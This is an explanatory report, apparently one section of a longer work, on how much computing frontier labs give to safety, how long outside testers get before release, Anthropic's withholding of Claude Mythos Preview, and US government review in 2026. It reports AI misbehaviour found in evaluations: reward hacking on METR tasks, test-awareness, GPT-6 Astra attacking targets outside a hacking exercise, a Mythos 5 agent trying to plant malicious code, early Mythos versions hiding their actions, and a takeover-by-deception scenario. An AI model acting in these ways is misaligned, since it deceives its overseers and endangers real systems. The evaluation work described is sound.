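Several governments now offer academics computing power as an alternative to company grants. The US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource since January 2024. It combines time on government supercomputers with services donated by companies, so it still partly depends on them. A government task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version. The pilot started with computing power equal to roughly 5,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. By mid-2025 it had supported more than 400 research teams, which would be about 12 chips per team if all of them had used it at once.

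European governments have bought larger machines. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips comparable to the H100, the Swiss machine that trained Apertus has 10,752, and JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000. Other sciences share some of this capacity. The Swiss AI Initiative receives over 20 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to running about 2,300 chips continuously.

The leading companies have far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that Anthropic probably had over 1 million at the end of 2025. The American pilot and the three European machines together have less than 3% of OpenAI's total.

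Public computing is still useful for safety, because studying a model takes much less computing power than training one. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H100s. A university with a few dozen chips can therefore test many open-weight models that it could not have trained.

### How much company computing goes to safety

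Companies can study frontier models at a scale that universities cannot, but they rarely disclose how much of this research they do. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own operations in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

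The 6% is hard to interpret. It covers one week, and a single large training run could change the share a lot. It leaves out the computing that serves customers, so safety's share of the company's total is smaller. Anthropic also decided what to count as safety work, and a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too. The company says it plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models. A safety team might need more staff or better ideas rather than more chips.

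Other published benchmarks are higher, though none measures quite the same thing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory at full speed that gives 5% of all its computing to safety and 50% to making models more capable, so safety gets about 9% of the research computing. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use.

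In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to that. OpenAI closed the team the same year. Anthropic's figure is for computing the company says it used, not computing it promised.

Even a small share of a large company's computing is a lot in absolute terms. If half of Anthropic's computing went to research, 6% of that half would equal at least 30,000 H100s, nearly three times the size of the whole Swiss supercomputer. Much of the research on how to control frontier models will therefore happen inside the companies that sell them, and the public will learn only what those companies choose to publish.

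### Limits on publishing at companies

A company can stop its researchers from publishing results that would help a rival or embarrass the company. In late 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. Gebru objected and left the company. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The month she left, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in one paper.

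More recent limits on publishing research have had more to do with competition. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. According to former and current staff, it had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. Google DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year. In December 2025, Wired reported that an economist had left OpenAI after complaining that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms.

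These accounts come largely from unnamed or departing employees, and some secrecy is justified. A company that finds a way to make its model give dangerous help should fix the fault before describing it, and publishing the details of a new training method could speed up rivals. But the same review process can hide results that are merely bad for business, and outsiders cannot tell which kind is being withheld. Published company research therefore probably makes the products look safer than the full findings would.

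Academics are freer to publish unfavourable findings about a model, but they need access to it first. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that a provider's terms of service can define what research is permitted and when the provider may suspend an account. Relying on companies for cloud computing may also draw researchers towards topics that suit those companies' platforms. With an open-weight model, researchers can run any test they like and publish the result without asking the developer.

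## How long models are tested before release

Outsiders can test a closed model before release only if its developer lets them. If competition makes companies rush, the time they give outside testers should have shrunk as rivals multiplied. It fell sharply after GPT-4 in 2023, but since late 2024 the published figures have mostly ranged from three days to three weeks, with no steady decline.

### From training to release

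Before releasing a language model that has learned from its main collection of text, the developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Along the way, engineers save copies of the model, called snapshots or checkpoints. They may also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

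When they release a model, most developers publish a system card describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 went on general release on 1 September 2026, while only approved users can use Mythos 5.1, which refuses fewer requests in sensitive fields such as biology. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and also gave versions of the model to outside evaluators.

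Some tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer. Others check whether it tends to misbehave, for instance by deceiving its user. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the safeguards and the developer repairs the weaknesses they find. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside testers advise but have no vote, although the US government reviewed some models in 2026.

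These stages overlap, because red-teamers may start on an early snapshot while engineers are still training the model. So "testing time" can mean the months since anyone first tested any version, or the few days one outside group had with a nearly final one.

### Published testing windows

Most figures below up to April 2026 come from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list and miclchen checked only part of it, so individual entries could be wrong. The later figures come from system cards and evaluators' reports. METR is a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, Apollo Research tests them for deception, and SecureBio studies biological risks. The UK institute is the British government's AI Security Institute.

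| Model | Release | Tester | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | March 2023 | various experts | about 6 months | testing as a whole |
| **GPT-4o** | May 2024 | various experts | about 2.5 months | start of red-teaming to launch |
| **o1-preview** | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | access until tests ended |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week | most of the work |
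| **GPT-4.5** | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | access to an earlier version |
| **o3** | April 2025 | METR | about 3 weeks | work |
| **GPT-5** | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | work |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | September 2025 | UK institute | 7 days | first access to launch |
| **GPT-5.1-Codex-Max** | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | work |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | testing |
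| **Claude Opus 4.6** | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | testing |
| **GPT-5.5** | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | testing of two early versions |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | June 2026 | METR | not stated | final version |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | access |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | September 2026 | UK institute | none | no access before release |
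| **GPT-6 Astra** | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | testing of a near-final version |

Trends in testing time differ by tester. METR's time rose from about a week per test in late 2024 and early 2025 to three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Mythos 5.1. It still had more time than at the start, although competition had grown throughout. The UK institute's time fell from about a week in autumn 2025 to three working days for Opus 4.6 and none for Mythos 5.1.

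Anthropic gave METR two weeks with its latest Claude model but gave the UK institute no time before release, so haste doesn't obviously explain the institute's exclusion. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute had recently found the previous model, Mythos 5, misbehaving in a cybersecurity test with live internet access. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, and a human rejected it. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls. Security concerns may therefore have contributed to the exclusion, but Anthropic's reason is not public.

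### Access, working time and versions

A week of access can leave much less than a week for testing, because evaluators must also set up their software, read the results and write a report. For Claude Opus 4.5, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of red-teaming. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release but worked on the evaluation for three weeks. OpenAI reported that METR had 15 days with o3, while METR reported three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted only working days.

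A developer also needs time to act on the results. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its launch. It gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release, and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. In less than a week, a company can adjust a filter or postpone the launch, but it could hardly retrain a frontier model.

The version tested also matters, because a result may no longer hold if the developer keeps training the model after the test. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Safeguards can also change late. Before GPT-5.5 came out, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the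 broken state of government evals* (2026).

METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, the model's unedited written reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company. In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR (2026) says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

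Information from a developer can partly make up for a short testing period. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran a few additional tests during its ten business days of access. Anthropic's material gave METR more evidence than it could have gathered alone, but METR's conclusions then depended on Anthropic's figures being right.

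Some outside scrutiny comes only after release. On 12 March, five weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 launched, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk. A review at that stage can correct the company's reasoning and influence the next model, but people are already using the current one.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The best-known evidence that competition shortens testing is a Financial Times article, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). It reported on 11 April that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test OpenAI's newest models, compared with months in the past. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

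OpenAI gave testers six months to test GPT-4 but has since given some less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

The Financial Times also reported two complaints about the quality of OpenAI's tests, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models for dangerous tasks, which means training them further in a subject such as biology to see how much harm a determined user could do with them. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the models it released. OpenAI said the checkpoints were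 nearly identical to the final versions.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. The reply, as reported, did not deny that testing had become faster.

Most of the critics were anonymous, but eight is a large number of sources, and testers are well placed to know how long they had. Some testers had more than days, though, as METR worked on o3 for about three weeks. The comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates how much testing time fell, because it compares six months for GPT-4's whole programme of testing and repair with the few days one group had for its part of o3's testing. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before release.

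GPT-4's testing began three months before ChatGPT was released, when competition was unusually light. Some Bing users already had an early version during the last five weeks of testing, so not all of it was strictly pre-release.

### More frequent and smaller releases

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and its next important model, GPT-4 Turbo, eight months later. In 2026 it released GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 Sol in June, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two cheaper GPT-6 models on 22 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 later that month.

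Six months of testing would not fit this timetable. If OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 for that long, counting from the day SecureBio started, the model would have come out a month after GPT-6 Astra. Even four more weeks of testing for GPT-5.6 Sol would have taken 40% of the roughly ten weeks before GPT-6 Astra came out.

However, many of these releases change little, and a small change may need less testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an upgrade that is no more capable overall than a model the company already sold. On Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmark results, Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, differences well within the margins of error.

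METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for only two weeks, but that was probably long enough. METR had already studied GPT-5 and concluded that further small improvements were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was examining, so it needed to check that the new model was only a small improvement. It compared the models' "time horizons", the length of software task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified.

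Automation is another reason that the length of a testing period can be a poor measure of how much testing was done. One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 1,000 chips could complete in just over eight days. OpenAI also had Astra redo the last step of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its employees' records to see how often it would misbehave. No group of human testers could have done this in six months, so Heidecke's defence has some merit.

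### Why newer models may need more time

Automated tests are useful only if they measure what they appear to measure, and this has become harder to establish. Models sometimes cheat on METR's tasks by exploiting faults in the test. When METR counted such runs as successes instead of failures, the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which did not change the conclusion. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same change raised the estimate from about 11 hours to more than 270. METR considered neither figure reliable and used other benchmarks and the general trend instead.

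Models can also detect when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well for that reason may behave differently in use. During Apollo Research's three days of testing GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the limited time, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Apollo had faced a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6 and gave no formal assessment, because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

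Tests of long tasks take longer to run. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser, and the model succeeded after 29 hours. Experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official version. A group with three days to test a model could finish only one such experiment, unless it ran several at once.

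Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. In the UK institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs where they more clearly forbade using the internet. The institute could not tell whether Astra did this because it had recognised the simulation, and was still running experiments on the question when OpenAI released the model.

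Short tests are easiest to defend for small upgrades to models that testers already understand. Astra was not such an upgrade, yet Apollo had less than a quarter as long to test it as METR had to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was. Apollo was one of several outside groups that tested Astra, so this comparison does not show the total amount of testing. Still, it suggests that developers do not reliably give testers more time when a model is more dangerous.

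Longer testing would not solve every problem. METR warns that companies may train models to hide misbehaviour better instead of removing it, and argues that conventional pre-release testing cannot rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems. This is one argument for the later proposals to place outside evaluators inside the companies.

### How far competition explains the trend

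The evidence covers a small, selected group of models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and developers took part in 12 of them. METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement. miclchen's list has only one entry for Google, which gives "a number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. Testing times are available only for models whose developers gave outsiders access, and only if someone published how long the testing lasted, so the companies that allow the least testing are probably missing.

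The record indicates that testing time fell sharply between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1-preview in 2024, even allowing for the different ways of counting it. Competition is a likely cause, because OpenAI gained several serious rivals in those months and the Financial Times' sources said it was hurrying to keep up with them. But OpenAI was also automating its tests and releasing models more often, and the figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed. The more frequent releases may also be a result of competition.

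Evidence since 2024 suggests that more competition does not always mean less testing. METR had more time to test GPT-5 than it had for o1-preview, even though OpenAI had stronger rivals by then. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models did shrink, which is more consistent with competition reducing testing, but that case involves only one tester and one company.

### Legal requirements before release

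The nearest thing to an official minimum is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most serious risks and methods of evaluation. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for "substantially novel systems". METR had access to GPT-5 for exactly 20 business days if its access lasted until the day before release. Every later window in the table is at most half that long, and the UK institute's three days with Claude Opus 4.6 were 15% of the recommended time.

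Developers may have complied with the code despite these shortfalls, because their own staff may have tested a model for much longer than the outsiders did, and the code leaves room for shorter evaluations. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety report, normally before release. They also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

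The EU's AI Act is binding, but it does not specify how long testing must last. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce serious risks. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside testing, so a company could comply by truthfully reporting that there was none. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January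 2027 and, after amendments, closely resembles California's law. Neither law sets a minimum testing time.

### What companies disclose

The American laws rely on publicity to make companies careful, but companies have become less open by at least one measure. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. A company gets one point for each of the index's 100 yes-or-no indicators that it satisfies. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing used to build a model, its abilities and risks, how the company tested them, and how people use the model after release.

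The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could score highly by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model. The fall in the average score also exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. The researchers revised the indicators for the 2025 edition and added developers such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the two averages are not based on the same companies or indicators.

Transparency scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Companies can therefore be much more open, at least if, like IBM, they do not compete at the frontier. Frontier developers' reasons for keeping training methods secret hardly apply to the dates when outside testers first received a model and finished their work. A rival could learn almost nothing from those dates about how to build a model.

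## Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not offer it to the general public. Only selected organisations could use it, to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic made its money by selling models like this one, so the delay was probably expensive. By contrast, OpenAI had nothing to sell when it held back GPT-2, and Google had a search business to protect when it held back LaMDA.

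### From internal use to public release

During training, Anthropic saw early signs that the model would be unusually capable and worried that it might damage the company's internal systems. For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to review a model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. An early version passed, and internal deployment began on 24 February, according to Anthropic's system card.

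The public found out by accident a month later. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of the model, in an open data store.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of this class |
|---|---|
| **24 February** | Anthropic's staff |
| **By 26 March** | also a small group of early-access customers |
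| **7 April** | also about 50 organisations that maintain important software |
| **2 June** | about 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements |
| **9 June** | the general public, with safeguards |

Anthropic called the limited release Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use, an average of roughly $2 million for each of the first 50 or so. The cost to Anthropic was lower, because it valued the credits at the prices it charges.

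Anthropic never intended Mythos Preview for general release. On 9 June it instead released Claude Fable 5, a close relative with extra safeguards, but US export controls soon forced it to withdraw that model for almost three weeks. The public first got a model of this class 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did, and nine weeks after the announcement.

### Anthropic's stated reasons

Anthropic withheld the model mainly because of its skill at hacking. In a few weeks, it had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Criminals could use the same skill to break into computers, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start while it developed safeguards against misuse.

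No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. Its leaders did so on their own judgement and could have changed their minds. The system card says the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it rates those risks as low. The policy would therefore have let Anthropic sell the model even though its leaders thought that was too dangerous.

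The end of the delay is harder to reconcile with the stated reasons for it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that the company had "yet to develop". One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and described its safeguards as robust enough. The company may have settled for less precise safeguards. On 2 June it wanted them to be both strong and precise, but Fable 5 passes most questions about biology and chemistry, and requests flagged as hacking, to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that the company accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model as soon as it safely could.

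Outside testers who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours attacking those safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

### How large the jump in hacking ability was

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two separate skills, both of which an attacker needs. The first is finding a vulnerability, or weakness, in a program. The second is developing an exploit, which means working out how to use a known weakness, for example to crash the program or take control of it.

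Mythos Preview made a large jump in exploit development. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to Epoch AI, people who thought the two models were equal were often looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

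The gain in finding vulnerabilities is much less certain. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model is better at finding vulnerabilities mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

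Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that wide access to them would probably force developers to patch software much faster. Its trend line implied that a model this good at exploits would not arrive until about November. The nine weeks between the announcement and Fable 5 were too short for the rest of the field to catch up, so the safety of the public release depended on Fable 5's safeguards and on how many flaws defenders had fixed by then. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic said that checking and patching them had become the bottleneck.

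### Explanations for the delay

Fear of misuse explains well why Anthropic planned to give defenders access first. That plan was already in the draft that leaked in March, so Anthropic did not invent it later to excuse a delay. Zvi's *Claude Mythos* contrasts the case with GPT-2, where OpenAI acted on a general worry about what text generators might do, while Anthropic could point to specific flaws in existing programs.

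Some security experts still thought the alarm excessive. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but said the wider reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its use in real attacks, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier said in the Financial Times column *Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity* that the same warning could have come six months earlier or later. The column adds that Anthropic had already claimed 500 serious discoveries with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy. This suggests that Anthropic had some freedom in choosing the threshold for withholding a model, though it doesn't mean the danger was invented.

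Legal and reputational risk gave Anthropic another reason to withhold the model, besides fear of misuse. A Chinese state-sponsored group had already used Anthropic's coding tool in attacks on roughly 30 organisations. The company was worth around $380 billion and was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*. A large attack traced to its newest model would have come at a very bad time, so L, the cost of an accident to the company itself in the earlier worked example, was unusually high. There is no direct evidence that this risk decided the matter, and the Glasswing announcement doesn't mention liability.

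The evidence for a shortage of computing power is stronger. The leaked draft said Mythos was very expensive to serve and that Anthropic would have to make it "much more efficient before any general release", as quoted in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. The April announcement did not give this reason. Five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers were already running into usage limits and outages.

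Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* helps to explain why a chip shortage makes it cheaper to delay a release. If every chip is already in use, a company can serve a new model only by taking chips away from the old ones. Suppose a chip earns $4 an hour running existing models and would earn $5 running the new one. Withholding the new model then costs $1 an hour per chip, not $5.

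Anthropic could also have benefited commercially from exclusivity and publicity. Stratechery points out that a limited release makes it harder for rivals to train cheaper models on Mythos's answers, which helps Anthropic keep its prices up. The limited release also gave early access to large companies that could afford to pay later. Altman, a competitor, compared the announcement to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, the essay that quotes him, adds that such talk invites governments to restrict the product.

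Stratechery had been among the sceptics and had compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf. After trying Fable 5, its writer accepted in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the cautious approach had been justified.

### Telling the motives apart

The most useful evidence comes from June, when Anthropic offered one model under two names, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two cost the same and, like the 5.1 versions that followed, differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them. Fear of misuse, or of being blamed for it, can explain that difference, but scarce chips can't, because a customer uses the same computing power either way.

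The June release also suggests that Anthropic did not plan to keep its best model scarce and expensive for long. Two months after Mythos Preview, it sold a close equivalent, Fable 5, to everyone for $10 per million input tokens. That was 60% less than the $25 it charged for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out.

Anthropic's motives between April and June are hard to separate because the safety and cost obstacles eased together. Fable 5 had new safeguards, and its lower price suggests that it was also cheaper to run. Even then, Anthropic was short of capacity and planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra. If only one obstacle had eased by April, the release date would have shown which mattered more.

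Anthropic's internal records could still settle the question, especially its revenue forecasts with and without a general release, its plans for allocating its chips, and dated results from safeguard tests. OpenAI's comparable records became public only because Musk sued.

### The gap between internal and public models

In late June, while Fable 5 was unavailable, the AI Futures Project published the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*. It argues that delaying a model's public release can be dangerous because the developer can still use the model. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and escape human control.

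The argument is that AI development runs in a cycle. A company uses a new model internally to help build a more capable successor, then releases the successor. If the successor can take over and has goals that lead it to, it does. Otherwise, it helps build the next model, and the cycle repeats. The catastrophe would come after a public release, but the model used inside the company would already have shaped the dangerous system's goals. Testing just before release would be too late, because a system that powerful might deceive its testers, and competition would push the company to release it anyway.

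A long delay before public release gives society less time to understand what AI can do and respond. It also limits the strongest tools to a few users and keeps them from outside safety researchers. The author thinks a limited release such as Project Glasswing misses most of the benefits of a public one, and tentatively recommends that the company delay public release only if it also slows development and internal use.

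A public model may also help people who want to build weapons or attack computer networks. The author thinks the risk of a global catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos is quite low, though, and would have preferred Anthropic to release it soon after training. For stronger models, the author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The effect of delay over one to five years is less clear, because public use also reveals risks and equips more defenders.

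The author is "far from confident" that policies which delay release do net harm, partly because public release lets rivals use a model for their own research or copy its abilities. That could speed up the whole field, which may be the greatest harm of public release. Delaying public release could also be a first step towards delaying internal use. The author describes the essay as less polished than usual.

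The reply on misuse does not really address Anthropic's concern, because the company also rated catastrophic risk as low and was trying to prevent cyberattacks that could be very damaging without threatening civilisation. The argument about successors fits later models better than this one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not yet speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, though it was less sure of this than for any earlier model.

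The essay's claim about where the scrutiny went is better supported. Anthropic reviewed the model for one day before wide internal use and kept models of its class from the public for 15 weeks. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company says it came to use the model "quite broadly", often with less human interaction than with earlier models. It calls the model unusually reliable but reports rare reckless actions, and says that earlier versions seemed in a few cases to hide what they had done. A longer review before internal use might have prevented some of this, but a public release in February would not have.

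### Profit and the date of release

Anthropic had less financial incentive to release the model immediately than the simple race models suggest. Its chips were already busy, so it gave up little revenue by waiting. Announcing the model was enough to impress customers and investors, so Anthropic got part of the benefit of being first without a public release. Its main rival, OpenAI, also did not immediately undercut it with a wide release. According to the Financial Times column, OpenAI gave a similar model to a limited number of customers within about a week.

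Anthropic therefore showed real restraint but gave up fairly little, so its decision is weak evidence that a company would accept a large loss for safety. A company would face a harder test if it had a dangerous model that was inexpensive to run, spare chips to run it on, and a rival about to release its own.

The case also shows that public release dates can be a misleading measure of when a capability first existed. Counting only public releases would date this class of model to June, although Anthropic's staff had it in February and about 50 other organisations had it in April. The fifteen weeks between first internal use and public release are longer than the two or three months between new frontier models. Outsiders could not have corrected the error themselves, because they learned when internal use began only from the system card, six weeks later.

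## The US government blocks and reviews releases in 2026

Anthropic decided for itself when to release Mythos Preview and who could use it. Two months later, in June 2026, the US government began to make such decisions too. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already in use and persuaded OpenAI to postpone the public release of another. Congress had passed no law on the subject, and President Donald Trump had just signed an order that described government review of AI models as voluntary.

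### The executive order of 2 June

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump cancelled Joe Biden's order requiring AI companies to send the government their safety test results. The hacking ability of Mythos Preview made officials reconsider. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an early draft of a new order allowed 90 days for reviewing a model. PBS reported that Trump declined to sign a draft on 21 May, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. The version he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days.

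The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details.

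Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as news reports often said, and that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the government finds a fault or runs out of time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

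The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. The government could still block a release under its other legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no specific reason, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer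 Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all users worldwide.

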